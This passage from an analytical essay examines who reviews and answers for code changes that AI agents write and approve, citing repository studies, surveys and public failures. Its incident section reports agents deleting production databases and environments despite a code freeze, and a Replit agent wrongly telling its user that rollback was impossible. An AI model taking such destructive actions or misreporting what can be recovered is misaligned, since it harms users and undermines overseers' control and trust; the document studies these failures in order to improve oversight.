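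The discussion should cover the engineer's reasons as well as the outcome. Because memory is unreliable, the engineer could write a sentence or two when approving the change about the main risk and how they checked it. An agent could write that note, so a colleague can also ask the engineer about it the next day. An engineer who repeatedly can't answer should face some consequence, such as losing the right to approve payment changes until they have learned more about the service. Dismissing people for a poor answer would probably make everyone refuse to approve changes.

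A colleague might ask what the payment change does if the processor's reply never arrives. An engineer who expected questions like this would have a reason to think about them before approving the change.

Even a conscientious engineer might miss a fault. In Cymek's circuit-board experiment, people who inspected boards after a robot missed more defects than people working alone, although they looked at as much of each image and took just as long. Accountability can make engineers try harder, but they still need to know how payment references work, and they may still miss a fault in code that a good agent has passed. So the shop should also tell approvers what its agent tends to miss, and have them read payment changes before they see the agent's verdict.

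These measures combine findings from cockpits, personnel selection and research on judgement in general, so their effect on code review is uncertain. A large firm could test them by telling a randomly chosen half of its approvers to expect questions, planting the same faults in the changes both halves review, and comparing how many each half catches. The test should run for several months to see whether any extra care wears off.

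## How closely people examine changes that agents write and review

Unlike participants in the experiments, people working in public repositories were doing their ordinary work and didn't expect a researcher to ask them about it. GitHub keeps the comments on each pull request, so researchers can count how often a person responded to an agent's change and read what they wrote. Researchers can't tell how much of the change that person read.

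### How often people respond to an agent's change

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They looked for review comments on each one and classified the commenters as people or agents, checking suspicious accounts by hand. They found no review of 61 per cent of the pull requests. Of those that were reviewed, 59 per cent had comments only from agents. A person took part in reviewing 16 per cent of all the pull requests.

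Some projects hardly review anything, so these figures may reflect the projects more than the agents. Duma and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using only repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests.

| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
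| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| A person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed changes: agents only | 58.8% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Reviewed changes: people only | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewed changes: both | 31.1% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People's comments that steered an agent | 28.4% | 25.9% | 1.6% |

In the shared repositories, agent-written changes were slightly more likely than human-written ones to be reviewed, and a person helped review about 30 per cent of each. Agents alone reviewed more than half of the reviewed changes, whoever had written them. Whether a change was reviewed depended much more on the repository than on who wrote it. Outside the shared repositories, about 74 per cent of agents' changes had no recorded review. The similar rates of human participation fit what practitioners told Rahman and colleagues, that AI authorship wasn't in itself a reason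 to reject a change.

The form of review differed between human-written and agent-written changes. Among changes that were reviewed, people reviewed 25 per cent of the human-written ones without agents, compared with 8 per cent of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with text-matching rules, whose results matched human labels on 772 of the 800 comments checked.

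This last difference depends partly on whom a comment addresses. Under the rules, an engineer's request to fix a failed check counts as human review if it is made to a colleague, but as steering if it is made to Copilot. The engineer may have read the code closely before making either request. The human review category also includes even comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Even with those counted, people left about 0.6 human review comments per reviewed agent-written change, compared with about 1.1 per reviewed human-written one.

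The study also has to count a silent approval as no review. If the shop's second agent had approved the payment change without commenting, the change would have counted as unreviewed, and so would a change that an engineer had studied for an hour and approved without commenting. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. If agents wrote simpler changes, people may have had less to discuss.

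### What has changed since mid-2025

The data are old by the standards of coding agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), which uses the same collection, dates the agents' pull requests to between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates the human-written ones to between January and June 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the agents' pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, which opens them through the account of the developer who launched it. That developer may have read the code before opening the pull request, and GitHub would not have recorded it.

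Since then, people seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work without reviewing it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked a different collection of public repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 per cent, roughly the same as for human-written ones.

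In 40.1 per cent of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 per cent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Under both author ownership and GitHub's rule against self-approval, the developer is the author, so many of these reviews still lack a second person.

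Agarwal and colleagues also point to a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers grew less strict over time, approving more of the agents' changes and commenting on fewer. Both trends could be real, because a project might start requiring a person to look at every agent's change while its individual reviewers become less careful.

In some busy projects, review by people remains rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 42 open-source repositories for AI research and development, which together merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. Human review tended to decline as the signs of automation increased. Some people, whom the study called "fleet operators", submitted unusually large numbers of changes, and only 3 to 7 per cent of their pull requests had a person's comment on any line of the code. The study identified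 these people by volume, not by whether they used AI, so a few may have been prolific without it. Comments on particular lines are also a narrower measure than the one Agarwal and colleagues used.

Meanwhile, agents began reviewing each other's work on a large scale. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests and found that agents had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 per cent. The number of agent-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. In more than four-fifths of the agent-reviewed pull requests, the same product wrote and reviewed the change, as when Copilot reviews Copilot, and so the writer and reviewer were most likely to share blind spots. The true total is probably higher than 248,641, because the method detects only agents that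 leave an identifiable signature. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't collect human reviews, so people may have examined many of these changes as well.

### Decisions without a recorded reason

A comment shows that somebody responded to a change, but not why the team accepted or rejected it. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked for those reasons. They started with 11,048 closed, agent-written pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars and removed 1,249 in which only bots had commented. From the rest, they took a sample of 717, and two people independently classified each one using its comments, test results and later edits.

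Of the 353 rejected changes in the sample, 35.7 per cent had failed in some visible way, for example by breaking a test. Another 31.2 per cent were rejected because of ordinary events in a project, such as somebody else fixing the problem first. The researchers could find no reason for rejecting the remaining 33.1 per cent. Often someone had closed the pull request without a comment.

The 364 merged changes had even less discussion. In 79.1 per cent, nobody had asked the agent for a revision or edited its work before the merge. Reviewers' feedback led the agent to revise 7.7 per cent, reviewers edited another 7.7 per cent themselves, and the rest were unclear. People had asked for revisions or made edits in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged changes but in only 1 of Codex's 167. Peralta and colleagues think this difference partly reflects the projects each tool was used in, since some have stricter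 tests and review habits.

A change merged without revisions may still have been handled carefully. It may have been a correct one-line fix that needed none, or developers may have corrected Codex's work before it reached GitHub. But if one of these changes later fails, whoever merged it will have to explain the decision from memory. A third of the rejections also have no written explanation, so a newcomer couldn't look up why the project had refused a similar change.

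### What engineers say about their own checking

Surveys can capture what happens before anyone writes a comment. In July and August 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people who review code at a large multinational software company, after interviewing 24 others (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. Most questions went to only some of the respondents, usually a few hundred.

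Thirty-five per cent of respondents said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Forty-seven per cent said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19 per cent said less often. More also felt pressure to review quickly. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Forty-nine per cent said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, and 26 per cent said less common.

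Using agents to review code didn't seem to relieve this pressure. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that a heavy workload leads people to adopt AI, rather than AI adding to the workload. Most users thought AI made their reviews better and faster, but 46 per cent worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on it.

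Seventy-one per cent of reviewers also agreed that their attention had shifted towards questions such as a change's design and purpose, and interviewees said that AI could deal with the smaller problems. This makes good use of people's time if the agent catches them. In the shop's case, the purpose of the change was fine and the fault was one moved line, so a reviewer who left the details to the agent would have missed it.

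Engineers make similar choices while an agent is still working. A permission request is a message asking whether the agent may do something, such as run a command or edit a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. They could choose more than one description of what they did:

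- 47.7 per cent read the requests carefully.
- 33.6 per cent skimmed them.
- 31.8 per cent checked which file the request named.
- 20.6 per cent approved by default.

A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed repetition and deadlines. One who had three hours to deliver some work described telling the agent to generate it, with the comment "I'm not going to read anything". But about three-quarters looked more closely when an agent's request involved writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected.

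This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on dangerous actions looking dangerous. If someone has asked an agent to improve retries, a small edit to a retry loop is expected and doesn't look obviously risky, even if it is dangerous. Permission requests also differ from pull requests because the person answering is in the middle of their own task and usually sees one action rather than a finished change.

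All of this is self-reported, like the Bashi AI engineer's account of checking reviews that agents had drafted, so people's real habits may be worse. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overstepped its task, a person had usually approved the action explicitly. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code with an AI label but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

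### When nobody has both authority and capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, offer a theory of where this leads. A person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it and the organisation treats them as having made it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the change does, why, and how it might fail, well enough to answer for it. A responsibility vacuum occurs when a change goes ahead and nobody has both. For a decision D, and every person or system E that might answer for it,

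Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D)).

The approver has the authority to approve the change but too little time to understand it. Someone else, perhaps a specialist on another team, may be able to understand it but have no say in the decision. Romanchuk and Bondar call the result "ritual review", in which people still approve changes but their decision no longer depends on understanding them.

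In their account, this happens because more changes need approval each day than a reviewer can properly understand. Suppose agents produce 60 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to read. Reading them all takes 15 hours. A reviewer who spends two hours a day reviewing, the upper end of the typical range in Newman's survey, can read eight changes, so the team needs eight such reviewers. If one reviewer must approve everything, each change gets two minutes.

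Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when agents produce changes too quickly for people to review, there is a point at which reviewers' understanding suddenly, rather than gradually, stops affecting their decisions. They also argue that more automated tests make this worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the test results instead of the code. Better tools and training can raise the ratio of changes to review capacity that a team can tolerate, but agents can always produce enough changes to exceed it. The team then has to choose between limiting the number of changes, making someone answer for whole batches or systems, and letting the system decide while the organisation accepts liability.

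The theory explains well how a team can follow all its procedures and still have nobody who understands what it merged. But the team can't tell from the ratio alone where the danger is. The reviewer in the example could skim all 60 changes for two minutes each, or read the eight riskiest properly and approve the other 52 unread. G and H are the same either way, but in the second case someone can still answer for the payment code.

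More tests can make approvals less meaningful, because an engineer who trusts a good test may understand less of each change, but they can also protect customers by letting fewer faults reach production. Romanchuk and Bondar don't deny this, since they are writing about who can answer for a decision, not how many defects get through.

Their conclusion also depends on assuming that each change needs its own approval and that nobody answers for the whole. At the shop, whoever allowed agents to approve payment changes can answer for that setting, even if nobody can answer for a particular merge. Unless dozens of other changes were waiting that day, the engineer could have read the few changed lines and stopped the merge, so the double charge may not even have been a case of a responsibility vacuum.

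The paper presents a model without data. It uses invented code as an illustration and says that its argument doesn't require measuring the threshold. That is true of the claim that some workload is too great for any reviewer, which few people would dispute. Whether real teams have reached that point is a separate question that can be tested.

If review has become a ritual, reviewers will approve faulty changes about as often as sound ones. A researcher could plant the same faults while varying reviewers' workloads, and see whether the two approval rates converge and whether they do so suddenly. To establish a vacuum, the researcher would also have to ask everyone with authority over a change, including its author, to explain it. One good explanation would rule out a vacuum. The claim about tests needs another comparison, in which all reviewers have the same time but only some see extra test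 results. It would be confirmed if those who saw the extra results opened fewer files and missed more of the faults that the tests don't cover.

Newman's survey partly fits the theory, since reviewers feel rushed and many authors can't explain their changes. But a reviewer who is less thorough than they would like may still reject bad code. Peralta's merged changes are no better evidence, because a merge without discussion could follow either a ritual review or a careful reading of a simple change.

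### Standards and missed defects

Many organisations haven't settled how people should review agents' work. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. The survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, and 325 of them finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that people can't keep up.

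Forty-seven per cent said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 14 per cent said they had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42 per cent had guidelines but applied them inconsistently, and 42 per cent left the standards to each team.

Despite the 47 per cent figure, 82 per cent of respondents in the same survey said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. How well they understood the code is less certain, as 58 per cent said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11 per cent said they mainly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

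LeadDev also asked who is accountable for a change's behaviour in production when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, which is almost exactly what happened at the shop. Forty-eight per cent chose the person who requested the change, and 14 per cent chose the person who approved it. Author ownership was the most popular answer, though not a majority. Respondents often don't understand every detail of the code they review, yet many would hold the requester accountable.

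The surveys and the studies of public repositories recorded whether a person took part in a review and what form the review took, but not how many defects it missed. The number of comments doesn't show how many defects remain, because a flawless change may get none and a change that got thirty may still charge customers twice. We therefore can't infer from the small number of human-only reviews in Duma's data that agents' changes were more dangerous, or from the growth of human review since then that they became safer.

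Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that Meta's RADAR system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. They also report that the changes RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. It filters them by source, by a score that predicts the risk of an incident, and by an agent's reading of the code. These changes would probably have caused fewer incidents than others no matter who reviewed them. The figures suggest that Meta can pick out low-risk changes but, like the Claude Code team's revert figures, they don't show what human review would have added. Meta could find out by having people review a random sample of the changes RADAR approves, before they are merged, and counting the faults they catch.

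Most organisations would have trouble running a simple before-and-after comparison. In LeadDev's survey, only 22 per cent of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, while 30 per cent said their organisations tracked how many tokens their AI tools used.

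## Who has answered after failures

Since few organisations track the defects that reach production, most of the evidence about who answers for them comes from failures that became public. These usually came to light because a customer complained online or a reporter saw an internal document, so the known cases aren't a representative sample. In the double charge, one agent wrote a harmful change, another approved it and no person looked at it before release. No well-documented case matches this exactly. In the closest one, people approved a change that one agent had helped to write and another had reviewed.

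### Two agents with too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build applications by describing them. The agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, but this was only an instruction to change nothing, and the agent could still delete the live data without anyone's confirmation.

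The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The customer therefore did the repair, and he had to disregard the agent's claim to do it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and a review of what went wrong. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones automatically, and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can't change live code. Vendors' contracts usually leave such losses with the customer, so Replit may well have done more than it had to. But Lemkin's posts had attracted a lot of attention, and a less prominent customer might have got only what the contract offered.

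Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar failure that December. The Financial Times reported that Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

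Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production.

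In both accounts, somebody had too much access, and Amazon required a second person to review production changes only after the failure. The accounts differ on which fact to call the cause. "User error" places responsibility on the engineer or whoever configured the role, but an individual engineer doesn't usually decide whether production changes need a second person's review. If peer review would have stopped this change, the company was responsible for not requiring it, and Amazon acted as though it agreed by changing the rule.

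Reports of this kind continued in 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a Cursor agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised. The article's summary wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anysphere makes it, so a reader seeking an explanation for the deletion would have gone to the wrong company. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and erased a finished season. Both failures came from giving an agent direct access, so they offer little evidence about code review.

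### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. It was one of four serious incidents in a week. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a staff meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

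*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that somebody deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. The article also cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for releases to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon called the report of new approval requirements false. It told Rogelberg for *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved code that AI had written and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

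The rule is therefore unconfirmed. Treadwell's note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped or a practice in one part of the company, or the newspaper may have misread the note. The only remedies Amazon has acknowledged are fixing the problem and updating its internal guidance.

Amazon's explanation is also a little hard to follow. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", although the engineer had relied on an AI tool's bad advice. It also says its systems let the team's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. This makes sense if "cause" means the lack of a limit on how much damage a mistake could do. An engineer who follows a bad instruction from a wiki shouldn't be able to take down a shop, whether a person or an AI tool found the instruction.

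A senior engineer might have known the wiki was out of date, so the reported rule could have helped. But it would have applied only if Amazon counted following an agent's advice as an AI-assisted change. It would also have needed senior engineers with time to spare. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, and engineers had told the Financial Times that job cuts left their units with more urgent incidents, a link that Amazon disputes.

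### Failures that passed an agent's review

The closest public match to the double charge comes from Moonwell, a lending service that runs as a set of programs on a blockchain. Borrowers deposit cryptocurrency as security. If the deposit falls too far in value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take the deposit, which is called liquidation. The programs get their prices from a component called an oracle.

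In February 2026 Moonwell changed its oracle settings. The token cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, so its dollar price should have been 1.12 times the dollar price of ether. The new settings left out the multiplication, so Moonwell valued cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. Automated traders began repaying tiny amounts of debt and taking the deposits.

Rekt's *Moonwell*, by anonymous authors, describes how the change was approved. A contributor opened the pull request, and the commit message listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. The change then passed human review, and holders of Moonwell's voting tokens approved it with 99.1 per cent in favour.

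Many people online blamed Claude, and Rekt writes that "the AI made the error". But the edits that Rekt credits to Claude, such as a check for negative prices, don't include the faulty price. It is unclear whether a person or an agent left out the multiplication. The developer Mikko Ohtamaa argued that this mattered less than the tests, because an automated test should catch such an error whoever makes it. Moonwell had tests, but none checked whether a price was plausible. The shop left a similar gap by testing only against a processor that always replied.

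Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the amount that people could borrow. Under the rules, correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period totalling five days, and liquidations continued in the meantime. The service was left with about $1.8 million in unpaid loans, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*.

The Cryptonomist's AI-written article *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports that 181 borrowers also lost a net $2.68 million, or about $14,800 each on average. Moonwell's team proposed paying $310,000 immediately, roughly 12 per cent of the total, and the rest from future revenue over up to a year. The token holders, who had voted for the faulty change, also had to approve this plan before the borrowers could be repaid.

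In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a less serious failure. A change was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed "multiple human and automated code reviews" and several kinds of test. Anthropic shipped it on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April.

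Anthropic doesn't mention whether an agent wrote the change, but it later tested its reviewing agent on the faulty pull requests. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic then changed the check that had failed by letting its review tool read additional repositories.

| Case | Who explained | Who repaired the damage | Who bore the cost | What changed |
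|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Chief executive | The customer | The customer, with a promised refund | Separate databases and a planning mode |
| AWS, December 2025 | Amazon | Presumably Amazon's engineers | Amazon, and any customers who needed the tool | Peer review for production access |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | Moonwell | Risk manager, then token holders | Borrowers and the service | Proposed repayment |
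| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Amazon | Amazon | Shoppers, and Amazon through lost sales | Internal guidance; Amazon denies the reported sign-off rule |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Users, whose usage limits Anthropic reset | More context for the reviewing agent and wider staff use of the public version |

Organisations mostly answered in their own names, as would be expected under Bovens's corporate accountability. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic publicly named an employee. A manager inside either company may still have blamed one engineer for the failure, but that is harder to know.

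Agents can also get blamed for failures they had no part in. In November 2026, Microsoft's office services failed worldwide for about a day, and the next day the US aviation regulator halted departures for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that both failures followed routine changes and that nobody has linked either to AI. Forlini (2026) writes in *'A failure of implementation'* that AI played an indirect part in some other outages, when IT teams rushed to install fixes for security flaws that AI had found.

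### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can get the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This limits the damage to the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

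One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the airline and the aircraft's designers had helped create a job in which pilots seldom flew manually and then had to do so in an emergency. Explaining the crash only by pilot error leaves out those earlier decisions.

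The crumple zone idea is easy to overuse. A person can take the blame for other people's decisions and still have made a real mistake, so the label doesn't settle whether they were at fault. Fault depends on what they could have done differently. The AWS engineer may have had a good deal of control, if they chose to let Kiro act with broad permissions. An engineer who isn't free to refuse a change is a clearer example of a crumple zone.

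### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if the system failed. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict her path correctly. Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking by one second, to avoid braking for false alarms. It had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

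The board found that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by a mobile phone, failed to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works).

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. It stopped testing in Arizona and put two people in each car when it resumed tests elsewhere.

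Vasquez deserved some of the blame, having had one task that could have been done by watching the road. But Vasquez hadn't chosen the braking delay or removed the second operator, and no individual faced a criminal penalty for those decisions. A decision not to prosecute a company doesn't mean it behaved well, because criminal liability requires much more than a badly designed safety programme.

An engineer who approves code usually has more control than Vasquez did, because the engineer can spend an hour on the diff or ask a colleague. The engineer's position is closer to Vasquez's when a firm removes the second reviewer, sends one person hundreds of changes and expects that person to notice the rare bad one. Whoever designed the job then has most of the control.

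### How people divide blame between a driver and a machine

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

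*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared mistakes by automated cars with mistakes by human drivers. Participants blamed both less when the situation was difficult, but blamed the automated cars more overall. The two studies are compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it acts alone but focus on a human who could have stopped it.

If this carries over to software, adding a human approver could change who gets blamed even when it prevents few defects. Customers might blame the shop or the vendor for a change that only agents had handled, but blame the engineer who approved an identical change. A firm could then protect itself from blame by requiring approvals that nobody has time to do properly. But these were quick judgements about invented deaths. A colleague who knows how little time the approver had may judge more fairly,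 as may a manager who has to work with the approver afterwards.

### Looking for causes without a culprit

Many software teams try to avoid this with a blameless postmortem. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes the practice, which has roots in aviation and medicine. After a failure, the people involved write down what happened and when, what each of them knew at the time, and which conditions allowed the damage. They assume that everyone acted in good faith on the information they had. They then list repairs to the system and make someone responsible for each.

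The main argument for this is that the person who made a mistake often knows the most about it, and will leave things out if telling the truth could get them fired. US aviation has a formal policy of this kind. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Anthropic's account of the fault that made Claude forgetful is close to a blameless review. The company gives dates, explains why its tests missed the fault, admits that a separate decision was "the wrong tradeoff", and lists what it will change. Amazon also reviews incidents, whether or not customers noticed them, under a process it calls Correction of Error. Its public description of the AWS failure as "user error" is less typical of a blameless review, in which reviewers would normally go on to ask why one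 user's error was enough to cause the failure.

The objection is that if no one is to blame, no one may have to answer. By Bovens's definition, an explanation doesn't count as accountability unless consequences are possible. Agents strengthen this objection because a team can truthfully write that an agent made the mistake, and write nothing more. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring systems, warns that without clear ownership and proper reviews, "the AI did it" becomes the standard explanation for every bug in production.

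Blameless review is harder to defend when failures repeat. Rekt counted three oracle failures at Moonwell in just over four months, and about $7 million in unpaid loans. A blameless review would have been reasonable after the first failure, but by the third, borrowers were entitled to ask who was supposed to have added a price check and why it was still missing.

In a 2012 essay on the practice at the online marketplace Etsy, the engineer John Allspaw argued that engineers who fully explain their mistakes are still accountable, because they have to help the company avoid repeating them. A team can go further and attach consequences to the follow-up. Nobody is penalized for missing a subtle fault, but someone who agreed to add a test by Friday and didn't has to explain that to a manager. Teams can also keep penalties for recklessness and for hiding what happened, without punishing people who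 are honest about an error.

### Repair without fault

Customers need a failed service restored before the postmortem is finished. Many companies therefore give each service to a team, which keeps it running for as long as it exists. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, summed up the arrangement in 2006 as "You build it, you run it." Team members take turns being on call, and the engineer on duty has to respond to any alert, whoever caused the problem.

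This assigns the repair according to which service failed and when, so it works even if nobody can tell which agent wrote a change or who asked for it. It also separates repair from fault, so the engineer who restores the old code isn't admitting fault, and colleagues don't have to agree on who was to blame before someone acts.

On-call engineers should be able to undo an agent's change and stop the agent from merging again. Moonwell's risk manager could limit borrowing within minutes but had no power to correct the price, and borrowers kept losing deposits while the formal process ran. A coding team can make the same mistake if only the author or an administrator can undo an agent's change.

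The arrangement can also be unfair to the team that owns the changed service. Suppose a sales team's agents merge dozens of changes into another team's service. The sales team gets its features, while the owners get the alerts and lose sleep. Even if nobody blames them, the owners have to deal with the results of decisions they didn't make. Letting them decide when agents may approve changes to their service would give control to the team that handles the problems.

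### After the double charge

At the shop, the payment team's on-call engineer would restore the old retry code, and the team would arrange the refunds. They could do both without deciding who was at fault.

The engineer who asked for more persistent retries is the most likely to take more than their share of the blame, because a hurried manager could describe the whole failure in one sentence that names them. Awad's results suggest that the manager might blame the agents too little. The manager could also overlook the administrator and the team that wrote the tests.

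In a blameless review, the reviewers would ask the engineer why reading the diff had seemed unnecessary. If the engineer honestly attributed this to the shop's approval setting, the shop would have found a cause that a reprimand might have hidden. The administrator could then agree to exclude payment code from agent approval by the end of the day, and the payment team could agree to add a test for a lost reply by the end of the week. If the administrator still hadn't changed the setting a month later and customers were charged twice again, the administrator would bear much more responsibility than the engineer did the first time.
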